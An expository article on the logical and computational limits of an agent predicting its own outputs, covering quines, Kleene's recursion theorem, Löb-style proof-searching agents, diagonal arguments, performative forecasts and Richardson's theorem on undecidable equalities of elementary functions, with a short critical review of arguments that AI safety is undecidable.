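# Limits on an agent's ability to predict its own outputs: undecidable equalities, Löb's theorem and self-reference

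## What it means for an agent to settle a statement about its own output

The study of self-prediction concerns how much a decision-maker can find out about its own decision before making it. It belongs to mathematical logic and to decision theory, the theory of rational choice. The decision-maker is treated as a computer program, so a question about its choice becomes a question about what the program will return. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and Stephen Kleene proved that no general method answers all questions of this kind. Decision theorists took up their results much later, when they tried to describe agents that reason about a world they are part of.

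Decision theory usually treats an outcome as a function of the agent's action. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts this with an agent that is part of its environment. Such an agent's choice is a fact about the environment, and the agent can reason about it like any other fact. It is then unclear what the agent is doing when it considers an action that it will not take.

### Two programs

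Call the agent A and the world U. Both are programs that take no input. A() is the action that A returns, written as a number, and U() is the utility that U returns, a number that measures how good the outcome is. U may run A along the way. *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial on agents of this kind, uses about the simplest world there is:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10
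    else:
        return 5
```

Vladimir Slepnev proposed the set-up in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The agent has the source code of both programs, so it has all the information about the world and only has to work out what that information implies. Since neither program takes an input, the code alone determines what each will return, a point Vladimir Nesov develops in *Controlling Constant Programs*. "A()=1" is therefore a mathematical statement that is true or false before anyone runs either program, much like a statement about the millionth digit of π. The agent settles the statement if it reaches the correct verdict by a reliable method.

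A might also run forever and return nothing, so "A()=1" would be false. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) allows for this even when the agent is a trained AI model and the code that runs it, because code with loops and calls to outside tools might never finish.

### How a program can contain its own code

To reason about A(), the agent needs the code of A. This seems to lead to a regress, because the code would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on. *Strange Loops*, a beginner's essay on self-reference, raises a similar worry about systems that reason about their own reasoning.

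For the code, at least, the regress never starts, because a program can rebuild its text instead of storing it. Consider this instruction: *Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who obeys it ends up with the same instruction on paper. The text contains one quoted copy of half of itself and nothing deeper. A two-line Python program does the same:

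```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template. The second prints the template with a quoted copy of the template inserted at `%r`. The `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` prints as a single percent sign. The output matches the program character for character. Programmers call such a program a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

The trick does not depend on Python. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Recursion Theorem*, first shows that a program can't output its own code just by printing a stored text, because the text is shorter than the program that stores it. The solution uses a program B that takes the code of any program M and outputs the code of a new program, "produce M's code, then run M on it". Given its own code, B outputs the code of "produce B's code, then run B on it". When this new program runs, it runs B on B's code, so it outputs its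 own code.

An agent must also be able to use its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 guarantees that it can. For any program T that accepts the code of a program and an input x, there is a program R that, on every x, behaves exactly as T does when given R's code and x. According to Moschovakis, in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Kleene stated and proved the theorem in the last two lines of one section of a short note. Hadzilacos explains that a programmer may write as if the language had an instruction "GetSelf" that supplies the program's own code. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, points out that R first reconstructs its own code and only then starts the task. Fenner also proves a version for two programs, each of which has the code of both. A and U need this version because A reasons about U and U runs A.

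### Running, predicting, proving, guessing

So A can have access to its complete source code, but it still has to work out what that code does. It can try to do this in four ways.

If A halts, any observer with enough time can learn its output by running A and waiting. A itself can do this only in the sense that it learns its action by taking it. An agent that began its deliberation by running a full copy of itself would start a real infinite regress, because each copy would begin by running another and none would ever return. Fenner sets an exercise about a program whose only instruction is to run itself on the same input.

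An agent predicts its output when it works out the answer by a shorter route than running its full computation, early enough for the answer to affect its deliberation. This is easy for many agents. If A runs a long, irrelevant calculation that is sure to finish and then returns 1 whatever the result, it can predict its output by reading the last line of its code.

Proving is stricter, since the agent must derive "A()=1" from axioms by fixed rules. Writing as Cousin it, in *AI cooperation in practice*, Slepnev sketched a program that does this. It searches all proofs up to a certain length for one that the program itself returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it tries the same with 2, then with 3, and if everything fails it returns 0. A reader can see all of its logic and still not know what it returns. (It returns 1, by a version of Löb's theorem, which concerns statements that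 follow from their own provability.)

Finally, the agent can assign a probability, say 0.7, to returning 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes learning agents that predict their own future actions along with their future observations. An agent can also be uncertain about its own code. In *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes*, Chandra, Liu and colleagues (2025) contrast the quine with a probabilistic program that has to guess its source code repeatedly.

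Anyone can find the output of a program that halts by running it, so no theorem makes that output unknowable. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* notes that a program can also determine whether another program halts within n steps, by running it for n steps. The limits apply when the answer must arrive before the run ends, when a single method must work for every program, or when the answer must come with a proof.

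### Provability, consistency and soundness

A formal system S consists of axioms and rules of inference, chosen so that a machine can check whether a text is a correct proof. S proves a statement if a correct proof of it exists in S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* uses Peano arithmetic as its standard example. Peano arithmetic has axioms for adding one, addition and multiplication, as well as a principle of induction. Under this principle, if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every natural number.

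Arithmetic can deal with programs because numbers can encode text. For example, *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to the letters a, b and c, and uses them as exponents of successive primes. The string "cabb" becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² × 7² = 29,400, and factorising 29,400 recovers the string. Source code is a finite text, and so is the full record of a run that halts, so numbers can encode both. "A()=1" therefore becomes the statement that some number encodes a complete run of A that ends with the output 1.

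S is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so its proofs are useless. S is sound if everything it proves about numbers and programs is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can prove false statements.

If A halts and returns 1, then even a weak S proves "A()=1", because one can turn the record of the run into a proof step by step. S also refutes "A()=2". The difficulties start with programs that do not halt.

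### The halting problem and Gödel's theorems

The halting problem is to find one program that determines, for any program and any input, whether that program ever stops on that input. No such program exists. One can run a program and answer "yes" if it stops, but waiting never justifies a "no", because a program that is still running might stop later. The usual proof, called the diagonal argument, assumes that a solution exists and uses it to build a program that does the opposite of whatever the solution predicts it will do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has likened this to an old argument that perfect introspection is impossible, because someone who could determine what they would do ten seconds from now could then do something else.

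In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) found that Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks credit with the result, contains neither the halting problem nor the familiar proof that it is undecidable. Turing's machines are designed to run forever, and his central question is whether a machine will keep producing digits forever, which is strictly harder to decide than the halting problem. Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still consider it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because the halting problem is easily seen to be equivalent to another problem that he did prove unsolvable.

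Gödel's 1931 first incompleteness theorem states that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statement neither proved nor refuted. Fenner derives a version of it from a program, R, that searches for a proof about its own behavior. R checks all texts one by one for a proof in S of "R never halts", and halts as soon as it finds one. If S proved that R never halts, R would find the proof and halt, and S would have proved a falsehood. So if S is sound, there is no such proof and R searches forever. "R never halts" is then true, but S does not prove it, and because S is sound, it does not prove the negation either. This argument assumes soundness; J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough for the general theorem. Adding "R never halts" to S as an axiom gives a second system that proves the statement in one line but still leaves other statements neither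 proved nor refuted.

The second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system with enough arithmetic does not prove its own consistency. In the argument about R, an outsider who trusts S can conclude that R never halts, but S cannot prove that this trust is justified. The theorem also gives an example of a consistent system that is not sound, namely a consistent S with the added axiom "S is inconsistent". The axiom is false, but adding it creates no contradiction because S cannot refute it.

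### Two meanings of "undecidable"

Logicians use "undecidable" in two senses, and confusing them causes many of the errors people make about self-prediction. *Undecidable Problems* (Poonen, 2012) gives an example of each. An undecidable *problem* is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions that no single program answers correctly in every case. One example is Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. An undecidable *statement* is one that a given system neither proves nor refutes, and "independent" is the clearer term for it. The continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite size lies strictly between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, is independent of the standard axioms of set theory if those axioms are consistent.

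A single yes-or-no question is always a decidable problem, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the example of a function that equals 0 if Julius Caesar liked cheese and 1 otherwise, which is computable whether or not he did.

It is tempting to infer from the halting problem that some particular agent cannot know what it will do. The inference fails. "Does A return 1?" is one question about one program, so it is not an undecidable problem. If A halts, the statement "A()=1" is not independent of S either, because the record of the run settles it. Only when A never returns anything can S leave "A()=1" open. (This holds for ordinary programs; an agent that consults a device which no program can imitate is a different case.)

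Undecidability and independence are still connected. Suppose that S proves only correct answers about a family of questions and settles every question in it. A program could then answer any of these questions by listing S's proofs until one settled it. So if the family is undecidable and S proves only correct answers, some of its questions must be independent of S. Poonen adds that there must be infinitely many of these, since a program could store the answers to finitely many exceptions.

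### An agent that acts on proofs

Slepnev's agent goes through the proofs in S up to some maximum length, collects every theorem of the form "if A()=a then U()=u", and returns the action a with the highest utility u.

In the world shown earlier, suppose the available actions are 1 and 2. S proves "if A()=1 then U()=10" from the code of U alone, by assuming that A() is 1 and following the first branch, which returns 10. It proves "if A()=2 then U()=5" in the same way. The agent compares 10 with 5 and returns 1, and U returns 10. Slepnev's own example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will not take a second box containing a thousand. The world program there runs A twice, once to fill the boxes and once to determine the payout. The agent proves that taking only the closed box yields 1,000,000 and that taking both yields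 1,000, so it takes only the closed box.

In logic, an "if–then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Once the agent in the simple world has returned 1, "if A()=2 then U()=5" and "if A()=2 then U()=1,000,000" are therefore both true. If the agent had found a proof of the second statement during its search, it would have ranked action 2 highest and returned 2. U would then have returned 5, and S would have a proof of a false statement. So if S is sound, the search never finds such a proof. The same reasoning keeps the agent from learning its decision early, because a proof of "A() is not 2" could be extended to a proof of the second statement in another line or two.

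Proofs that A() is not 2 exist. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a later post by Slepnev, observes that in a computable world even absurd claims about untaken actions are provable. But the obvious proof retraces the agent's whole run, including its proof search, so it is longer than the search allows. Soundness gives less protection against theorems that put the utility of an action too low. If the agent stops at such a theorem, it avoids the action, and nothing that happens afterwards contradicts the theorem.

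## Why no agent can always predict its output in advance

Slepnev's agent does not learn its decision early, because its search stops before it reaches the proofs that would reveal the decision. More generally, no method of prediction works for every agent, whether the method uses proofs, simulation or anything else a program can do.

### The diagonal argument

Suppose that agents return 0 or 1, and let P be any program that takes an agent's source code and tries to return the agent's output. The following agent consults P about itself and does the opposite:

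```
def A():
    me = GetSelf()
    if P(me) == 1:
        return 0
    else:
        return 1
```

GetSelf supplies A's own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows.

If P halts on A's code, its answer is wrong, because A returns 0 when P returns 1 and returns 1 when P returns 0.

If P never halts on A's code, A waits forever and returns nothing. P makes no false prediction only because it makes none at all, so it also fails to predict that A never returns anything.

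The second case occurs with the most obvious predictor, a simulator that runs the agent and outputs whatever the agent returns. The simulator is right about every agent that halts. But the A that consults it in effect begins by running a full copy of itself, so neither A nor the simulator ever finishes. In general, any predictor that is right about every agent that halts must sometimes run forever.

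A is still predictable, since some program prints the right answer about A. One could even add that answer to P as a special case, but that would create a new predictor, and the same construction yields a new agent whose output contradicts that predictor's answer.

Learning from experience does not help either. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers predictors that see every earlier bit of a sequence before they predict the next one. For any such predictor, Legg builds a program that runs the predictor on the sequence so far and outputs the opposite bit. The predictor is wrong at every step, although the program is longer than the predictor by only a fixed amount. If the predictor guesses at random, the program outputs the bit that the predictor is less likely to guess, and the predictor does no better than about chance. Legg also shows that, for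 any limit on program length, some predictor eventually learns to predict every sequence that programs within the limit generate, but that predictor must be about as long as the limit.

### The same argument with a clock

Real agents have deadlines, so suppose the predictor P has T steps to answer, and count no answer by then as 0. Let the agent A run P on A's own code for T steps and return the opposite of P's answer. Then A always halts, and P is always wrong about it. A needs only slightly more than T steps, because it must also reconstruct its code, count P's steps and flip the answer. A predictor with more time can run A to the end and report the result, but on equally fast hardware it would finish after A has acted.

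*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) extends the argument to all agents at once. Lloyd numbers all the "deciders", his word for systems that answer yes-or-no questions, and numbers the questions as well. Every decider has a time limit, and failing to answer in time counts as "no". He then defines a function g whose value for question k is the opposite of decider k's answer to question k. If g were one of the time-limited deciders, it would have a number, say 12, and its answer to question 12 would have to be the opposite of itself. So no decider computes g within the limit. But a method that predicted every decider within the limit could compute g just as fast, by predicting decider k and flipping the answer. Any general method of prediction must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider takes to decide.

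Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used this argument in 1965 to prove that programs given enough extra time can solve problems that no program solves within the original limit (the time hierarchy theorem). Their method computes g in about T² steps, which is more than A needs, because computing g requires imitating every decider, while A contains only one predictor.

Lloyd concludes that people feel free because they cannot know a decision without going through a process at least as involved as making it. Lloyd proposes a test with four questions. Am I a decider? Do I decide by reasoning that a computer could simulate? Can I model my own behavior and that of others? Can I predict my own decisions beforehand? According to Lloyd, anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. But the theorem only rules out a method that predicts all decisions in time, so someone who can predict most of their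 decisions may truthfully say so. For example, Lloyd ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos at the same restaurant for years. Lloyd's wife always knew the order in advance, and the theorem does not rule out Lloyd knowing it too.

Speed also probably has little to do with freedom. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) imagine a computer in a locked safe that simulates a cook choosing breakfast. Whether the cook chose freely cannot depend on whether the simulation finishes before or after breakfast. Krumm and Müller think it matters more whether every successful simulation has to reproduce the cook's thoughts. They conjecture that this is typically so but have not proved it.

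### Wolpert's inference devices

David Wolpert's version of the argument, in *Physical limits of inference* (2007), uses no programs or clocks. It starts from the set of all possible histories of the universe. An *inference device* is anything in the universe that has a setup, such as the question someone types into a computer, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. The device *infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?"

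No device can infer its own conclusion, because it would have to correctly answer, among others, the question "Is your conclusion 'no'?" If it concludes "yes", it is wrong, because its conclusion is not "no". If it concludes "no", it is also wrong, because its conclusion is "no".

Wolpert describes a computer that has to predict a later state of the world that depends on what the computer displays now. Even if the programmer knows the right answer and stores it in the program, the computer is not guaranteed to display it, because displaying it can make it false. This reasoning does not depend on how the computer works, so a faster computer or even a halting oracle would not help.

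Two devices cannot each infer the other if any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. If they could, the first device would have a setup that makes it correctly answer whether the second's conclusion is "no", so its conclusion would be the opposite of the second's. The second would have a setup that makes it correctly answer whether the first's conclusion is "yes", so its conclusion would be the same as the first's. Both setups could be in place at once, and the two conclusions would then have to be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

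Wolpert also defines *strong* inference, in which one device can force the other into any setup and still infer its conclusion. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restates the result that two devices can never strongly infer each other, whether or not their setups are compatible. Wolpert shows that for every quantity there is a possible device that infers it, so these limits do not make any particular quantity impossible to infer.

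### An experiment that contradicts its forecast

Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (August 2026), turn the argument into a design for a laboratory experiment. Their theorem makes two main assumptions:

- The predictor is a deterministic program with a known maximum running time. It receives a complete description of the experiment, including the control program and the rule for reading the result.
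- Within a single run, the experiment can execute the predictor on a description and use the first bit of the forecast to set a control before the final reading.

Under these assumptions, for every predictor there is an experiment whose recorded bit is the opposite of the predictor's forecast. The proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem to give the experiment its own description, just as A has its own code. If the predictor's running time grows polynomially with its length, so does the experiment's.

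Wani and colleagues propose building the experiment with an interferometer. A half-silvered mirror splits a single photon's path into two arms, a second one recombines them, and each exit has a detector. A device in one arm can shift the phase of the light. The photon always reaches the first detector if there is no shift, and the second if the shift is half a wavelength. The controller receives the predictor's forecast of which detector will click, then chooses the setting that sends the photon to the other one.

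The photon must still be on its way when the setting takes effect, so its path must be long. One current quantum controller takes 446 nanoseconds to process a measurement and respond, during which light travels about 134 metres in a vacuum. Imperfect interference would also send some photons to the wrong detector. With a visibility (a measure of the contrast between the exits) of 98%, about 1% of photons would go to the wrong one.

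Wani and colleagues report no measurements, and a successful run would reveal nothing new about quantum physics. They say the contradiction comes from self-reference and that classical computation is enough to produce it. A computer that switches on a lamp whenever it predicts the lamp will stay off would illustrate the same point.

They also argue that a predictor cannot avoid being wrong by using random numbers, because the experiment reads the forecast it produced and reverses it. This holds for a forecast made inside the run, but a second copy of the predictor, outside the experiment and with its own random numbers, could be right by luck. If each copy answers 1 with probability q, the outside copy is right with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half.

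As a remedy, Wani and colleagues propose "Gödel-safe" controllers, which prevent any analysis of the experiment's description from influencing, within the same run, a control that can affect the result. Sensor readings may still guide the run, and the analysis may be logged or influence later runs. Current systems for quantum error correction already meet this condition, because their decoders respond to measurements without examining their own programs. The restriction makes controllers less flexible. For example, a decoder could not inspect its own queue of instructions and speed up when the queue grows.

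For hardware, they suggest keeping the description in a separate memory that the predictor cannot read during the run. This is not enough by itself, because a program can rebuild its own description without reading it from storage, as a quine does, and then run its own copy of the predictor. The designers would also have to stop the controller from running such programs.

### The premise that does the work

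The line `if P(me) == 1` in A's code makes A's action depend on the prediction, and A does the opposite of what is predicted. Philosophers discuss the same situation as the "paradox of predictability".

A's output can depend on the prediction even when the prediction is kept secret. If P is an ordinary program, A can run a copy of it. The argument fails if A cannot run P in time, lacks information that P relies on, or ignores the forecast. An agent that runs P on its own code and returns whatever P predicts makes every forecast true. This holds even if P answers at random, provided that A reads P's answer instead of running a copy.

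A prediction can influence an agent's action and still be correct, provided it remains true after the agent reacts to it. If the prediction must be 0 or 1, neither value is correct for an agent that always does the opposite of what it is told it will do. If the prediction can be a probability, a correct one may exist. Suppose the agent, told that it will act with probability p, acts with probability 1 − p. A prediction of 0.9 is wrong because the agent then acts with probability 0.1, but a prediction of 0.5 is correct because the agent then acts with probability 0.5.

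This correct forecast is a *fixed point*, a prediction that remains correct after the agent has reacted to it. It gives the right probability but doesn't show what the agent will do on a given occasion. The agent must also be able to randomise. Reflective oracles are idealised devices that randomise where no definite answer is stable. They make correct forecasts of this kind possible for programs that consult predictions about one another.

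### When a public forecast can come true

Economists met this problem before computer scientists did. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasts must fail, because people react to a published forecast and so change the outcome. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued in reply that a correct public forecast exists whenever people's reaction is continuous, which means that a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

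Let p be the forecast, a number from 0 to 1, and let R(p) be the outcome, also from 0 to 1, after people react to the forecast. The difference R(p) − p is at least zero when p = 0 and at most zero when p = 1. If R is continuous, the difference must therefore equal zero for some p. For that p, R(p) = p, so the forecast comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts that consist of several numbers.

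Suppose some voters move to the underdog, so that a candidate's share of the vote is 66% minus a fifth of the published forecast. A forecast of 60% then produces a result of 54%, but a forecast of 55% produces 55% and is correct. A pollster could find the correct forecast by repeatedly replacing the forecast with the result it would produce. Starting at 60%, the successive results are 54%, 55.2% and 54.96%, which approach 55%. This method fails for the contrary agent, which reacts too strongly. From a starting forecast of 0.9, the corrections alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 forever.

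Strong reactions to a forecast can also make more than one forecast correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives a formula for the probability of a bank run after an expert publishes a forecast of it. Under this formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once published. An expert who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, although the choice matters greatly to the bank. If the outcome always moves by less than some fixed fraction of any change in the forecast, as in the election example, only one forecast is correct.

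The argument fails if the agent's response has a sharp threshold. Suppose an agent's probability of acting is 1 if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. No forecast is correct, because R jumps from 1 to 0 without passing through the values between. If the agent instead randomises near the threshold, so that its probability of acting falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51, then 0.5 is a correct forecast.

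A deterministic agent's outcome is always 0 or 1, so its reaction to a forecast is continuous only if it is the same for every forecast. The 1954 result therefore fits crowds better than individuals. If a thousand voters each have a different sharp threshold, the vote share changes in steps of a tenth of a percentage point, and some forecast is correct to within one step. If many voters share a threshold, there may be no forecast that is even nearly correct. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some critics consider continuous reactions so unrealistic that the result rarely applies.

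Even so, the result shows that some predictions can take account of their own effects. Wolpert, who proved that no device is infallible, also accepts this and points out that control engineers routinely make such predictions.

### Claims about autonomy, self-knowledge and safety

Several authors draw much broader conclusions from results like these. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, argues that every autonomous system has undecidable behavior. Azadi calls a system autonomous if it has internal states that do not depend only on its current input, chooses its actions partly by its own internal logic, and can read and change its environment. The proof sets the internal logic equal to the rules of a universal computer, which can run any program, and uses the environment as memory.

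This shows that some autonomous systems are universal computers, but the theorem is about all of them. A thermostat that counts its readings and switches the heating off at every tenth one meets the definition of an autonomous system, yet one can work out everything it will ever do in a room with finitely many possible states and fixed rules. Azadi's first theorem also requires the system to aim for arbitrary goals, but the undecidability theorem drops this condition.

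Azadi next argues that undecidability implies *computational irreducibility*, which means that no method predicts a system much faster than running it. The argument relies on starting states from which it is undecidable whether some event will ever happen, but no such states exist, because a question about a single starting state is always decidable.

In *Dual Computational Horizons* (December 2025), Ganguly argues that no agent can compute, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead it can predict. In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially. If an error grows by a factor of e (about 2.718) every day, and the agent can tolerate an error 1,000 times as large as the initial one, its forecasts are useful for ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 days. Ganguly gives a general formula for this horizon, but claims that an agent cannot always compute its own because it would have to check its accuracy for every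 starting state and every future time.

Ganguly's proof that this task is undecidable fails because it only compares the task to the halting problem. To prove undecidability, it would have to show how a program that performed the task could be used to solve the halting problem. The appeal to Gödel's second theorem does not supply this step, since a system that cannot prove its own consistency may still prove that a particular forecast stays within a given error. Even a complete proof would rule out only a single method that works in all environments. An agent in one known environment could still find out its horizon there.

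The third conclusion is that nobody can be assured that an advanced AI system is safe. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss an argument that Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published in 2021. It concerns an AI system that runs some program and starts to harm people if the program halts. A method that determined the safety of every such system would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that by the same reasoning no general method can determine whether a program behaves like a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators.

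Their own argument is about particular systems. They claim that no intelligent system can predict the result of its deliberation with certainty. If a simple method existed for predicting whether a system is safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply it to itself and learn the result in advance. They conclude that no such method exists.

They defend the first premise as intuitively plausible but do not prove it. The premise is false for an agent that always returns 1 after deliberating at length. They also assume that the method must be simpler than the system, although an outside examiner could use a slower and more complex method. They concede that the argument does not rule out predictions with high probability, since people make these about themselves all the time, such as that they will not have ice cream for dinner.

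An agent can know that its choice will be safe without knowing what it will choose, but the argument treats the two as the same. Suppose the last line of a program replaces any output that is not on a list of permitted actions with one that is. Anyone can then prove that the program's output, if it produces one, will be on the list. The agent can prove this too before it deliberates, but it still has to deliberate to find out which action it will take. Nobody knows how to write such a list for everything an advanced AI system might do, but that difficulty does not come from self-prediction.

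## Richardson's theorem: no method decides every equality of elementary functions

The contrary agent defeats its predictor by consulting it and doing the opposite. Richardson's theorem places a similar limit on ordinary calculus, where the formulas are not designed to defeat a predictor. Elementary functions are those that one can write with numbers, x, arithmetic, composition and functions such as sine, exponential and absolute value. By the theorem, no program can determine, for every pair of such formulas, whether they define the same function. These formulas can encode programs, and one can write an agent's output as an equality between two of them.

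### What the theorem covers

Daniel Richardson proved the theorem in 1968. It concerns functions of one real variable x that can be built from x, sin x, eˣ, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 (the natural logarithm of 2) by adding, subtracting, multiplying and composing (putting one function inside another). Examples are sin(x² + π) and eˣ · sin(x³) − 3/4. Division is not allowed, so every function in the class has a value at every real x.

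No single program correctly answers either of these questions for every function f in the class:

- Is f(x) negative for some x?
- Does f have a zero, that is, is f(x) = 0 for some x?

If the class also includes |x|, the absolute value of x, no program answers this question in every case either:

- Are f and g the same function, that is, is f(x) = g(x) for every x?

The proof turns the halting problem into these questions step by step. The steps below follow Poonen's version, which needs neither eˣ nor ln 2.

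### Equations that encode programs

The proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900, which is to decide whether a given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. No program can do this for every equation, because any program can be converted into an equation that has an integer solution exactly when the program halts, and no program can decide in every case whether another halts.

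Let p be a polynomial with a parameter a and unknowns x₁, …, xₙ, and consider the values of a for which p = 0 has an integer solution. For p = a − x², these are the perfect squares, so the equation has a solution for a = 9 but not for a = 10. For any p, a program can list these values by trying every combination of integers for a and the unknowns, and printing a whenever the equation holds.

Martin Davis conjectured in 1953 that the converse is also true, so that for every set of integers that a program can list, some polynomial equation has solutions exactly when a is in the set. In 1961 Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson proved this for equations that may also contain unknowns as exponents, as in 2ˣ. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich showed how to express exponentiation with polynomials, which completed the proof.

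All programs can be numbered, and a program can list the numbers of those that halt. It runs program 1 for one step, then programs 1 and 2 for two steps each, then programs 1 to 3 for three steps each, and so on, printing a program's number once that program has stopped. So there is one polynomial p, with a parameter a, such that p = 0 has an integer solution exactly when program number a halts. A method that solved Hilbert's tenth problem would therefore also solve the halting problem.

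### A function that dips at integer solutions

The halting problem has now become a question about integers, but x in Richardson's theorem can be any real number. The sine function connects the two, because sin πx is zero exactly when x is an integer. Given p, define

L = −2 + 4p² + G · (sin² πx₁ + … + sin² πxₙ)

where G is positive. The term 4p² is a penalty for failing to solve the equation, and the sine term is a penalty for not being at integers. At an integer solution both penalties are zero, so L = −2. The task is to make G so large that L stays above 1 everywhere except very close to an integer solution.

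With one variable, G = 20 is enough for two small examples. Let p = x² − 4, which is zero at x = 2. Then L(2) = −2 + 0 + 0 = −2. L is at most 1 only within about 0.11 of 2 or −2, and L(2.5) = 38.25.

Now let p = x² − 2, which has no integer solution. At x = √2 ≈ 1.414 the equation holds, so the first penalty is zero, but √2 is far from any integer, so the sine term adds about 18.6 and L is about 16.6. The lowest value of L is about 1.69, near x = ±1.04, so L stays above 1 everywhere. With G = 1 the construction would fail, because L(√2) would be about −1.07 even though no integer solves the equation.

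A suitable G exists for every p. At an integer k, p is a whole number, so if it is not zero, 4p² is at least 4 and L is at least 2. For L to fall to 1 near k, |p| would have to shrink from at least 1 to about 0.87. If the slope of p near k is never steeper than M, x must move at least 0.13/M away from k before that can happen. At a distance d of up to one half from an integer, |sin πx| is at least 2d, so the sine term is by then at least G × 0.067/M². Setting G = 50M² makes this term larger than 3, which keeps L above 1. Polynomials can get steeper as x grows, so G must grow too, but G can be a polynomial. The same reasoning works with several variables.

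If p = 0 has an integer solution, L is therefore below −1 in some places and above 1 in others. If it has none, L is above 1 everywhere.

### Many variables in one

The polynomial that encodes the halting problem needs several unknowns. Polynomials in a single unknown are too easy, because a nonzero integer solution must divide the last nonzero coefficient, which leaves only finitely many candidates to check. Richardson's theorem, however, is about functions of one variable. The proof gets from several variables to one with a curve that passes close to every point in space:

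(x sin x, x sin x³, x sin x⁵, …, x sin x²ⁿ⁻¹)

The two-coordinate case shows why this works. Suppose the curve has to pass near the point (3, −7). Around x = 100, the first coordinate swings between about −100 and 100, so it equals 3 for some x near 100. If x then increases by only 0.0002, x³ increases by about 2π, and the second coordinate goes through its whole range from about −100 to 100, including −7. The first coordinate changes by at most about 0.02 over the same interval. Starting from a larger x brings the curve closer to the point. Each further coordinate contains a higher power of x, so it oscillates faster than the one before.

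Let F(x) be the value of L at the point the curve reaches at x. If L is above 1 everywhere, so is F. If L equals −2 at some integer solution, then L is below −1 at every point close enough to that solution, and the curve passes through some of those points. The curve might never hit the solution exactly, which is why the construction leaves a gap between −2 and −1. The curve also passes through points where L is above 1, and since F is continuous, it equals zero somewhere in between.

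Every program number a thus gives a formula for a function F. F is negative somewhere and has a zero if program a halts, and is positive everywhere if it doesn't. No method can therefore answer either of the two questions that do not involve absolute value, since it would also decide whether any given program halts.

### Equality

|f(x)| equals f(x) when f(x) is zero or positive, but not when it is negative, so f and |f| are the same function exactly when f is never negative. If a program could decide every equality between formulas, it could compare F with |F|. It would answer "different" if program a halts and "the same" if a runs forever.

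Poonen mentions automatic homework graders, which sometimes have to determine whether a student's formula defines the same function as the correct one. No grader can do this for every formula that Richardson's theorem covers.

Richardson used the same construction to show that one cannot always decide whether a function has an elementary antiderivative. The function e^(x²) has none, as Joseph Liouville's work in the nineteenth century shows. With absolute values one can write a formula σ that turns every number below 0 into 0, turns every number above 1 into 1, and leaves the numbers between them unchanged:

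σ(x) = ½(|x| − |x − 1| + 1)

If F is above 1 everywhere, the product σ(−F(x)) · e^(x²) is zero everywhere, and its antiderivative is a constant. If F falls below −1 somewhere, the product equals e^(x²) on some interval and has no elementary antiderivative there. A method for recognising which functions have an elementary antiderivative would therefore solve the halting problem.

Paul Wang found a similar problem with integrals over an infinite range. The integral of 1/((x² + 1)F(x)²) over the whole line is finite and smaller than π if F is always above 1. If F crosses zero, the integral is infinite because the integrand grows so fast near the crossing.

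### Easy cases and hard families

The equality is easy to decide in both worked examples. For p = x² − 4, L is negative at 2, so L and |L| are different functions. For p = x² − 2, L is never negative, so they are the same. Like every undecidability result, the theorem rules out only a program that answers correctly for every member of the family.

If two functions f and g covered by Richardson's theorem differ, a program can always confirm it. They must differ at some rational number, so the program can compute both at more and more rational numbers, to more and more decimal places, until it finds the difference. If f and g are the same, this search never ends, so it can't confirm that they are equal.

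A long search that finds no difference is also weak evidence that two expressions are equal. For example, the equation x² − 61y² = 1 has no whole-number solution for any y from 1 to 226,153,979, but it has one for y = 226,153,980. For equations that encode programs, no computable formula can tell us when it is safe to stop searching, because such a formula would solve the halting problem.

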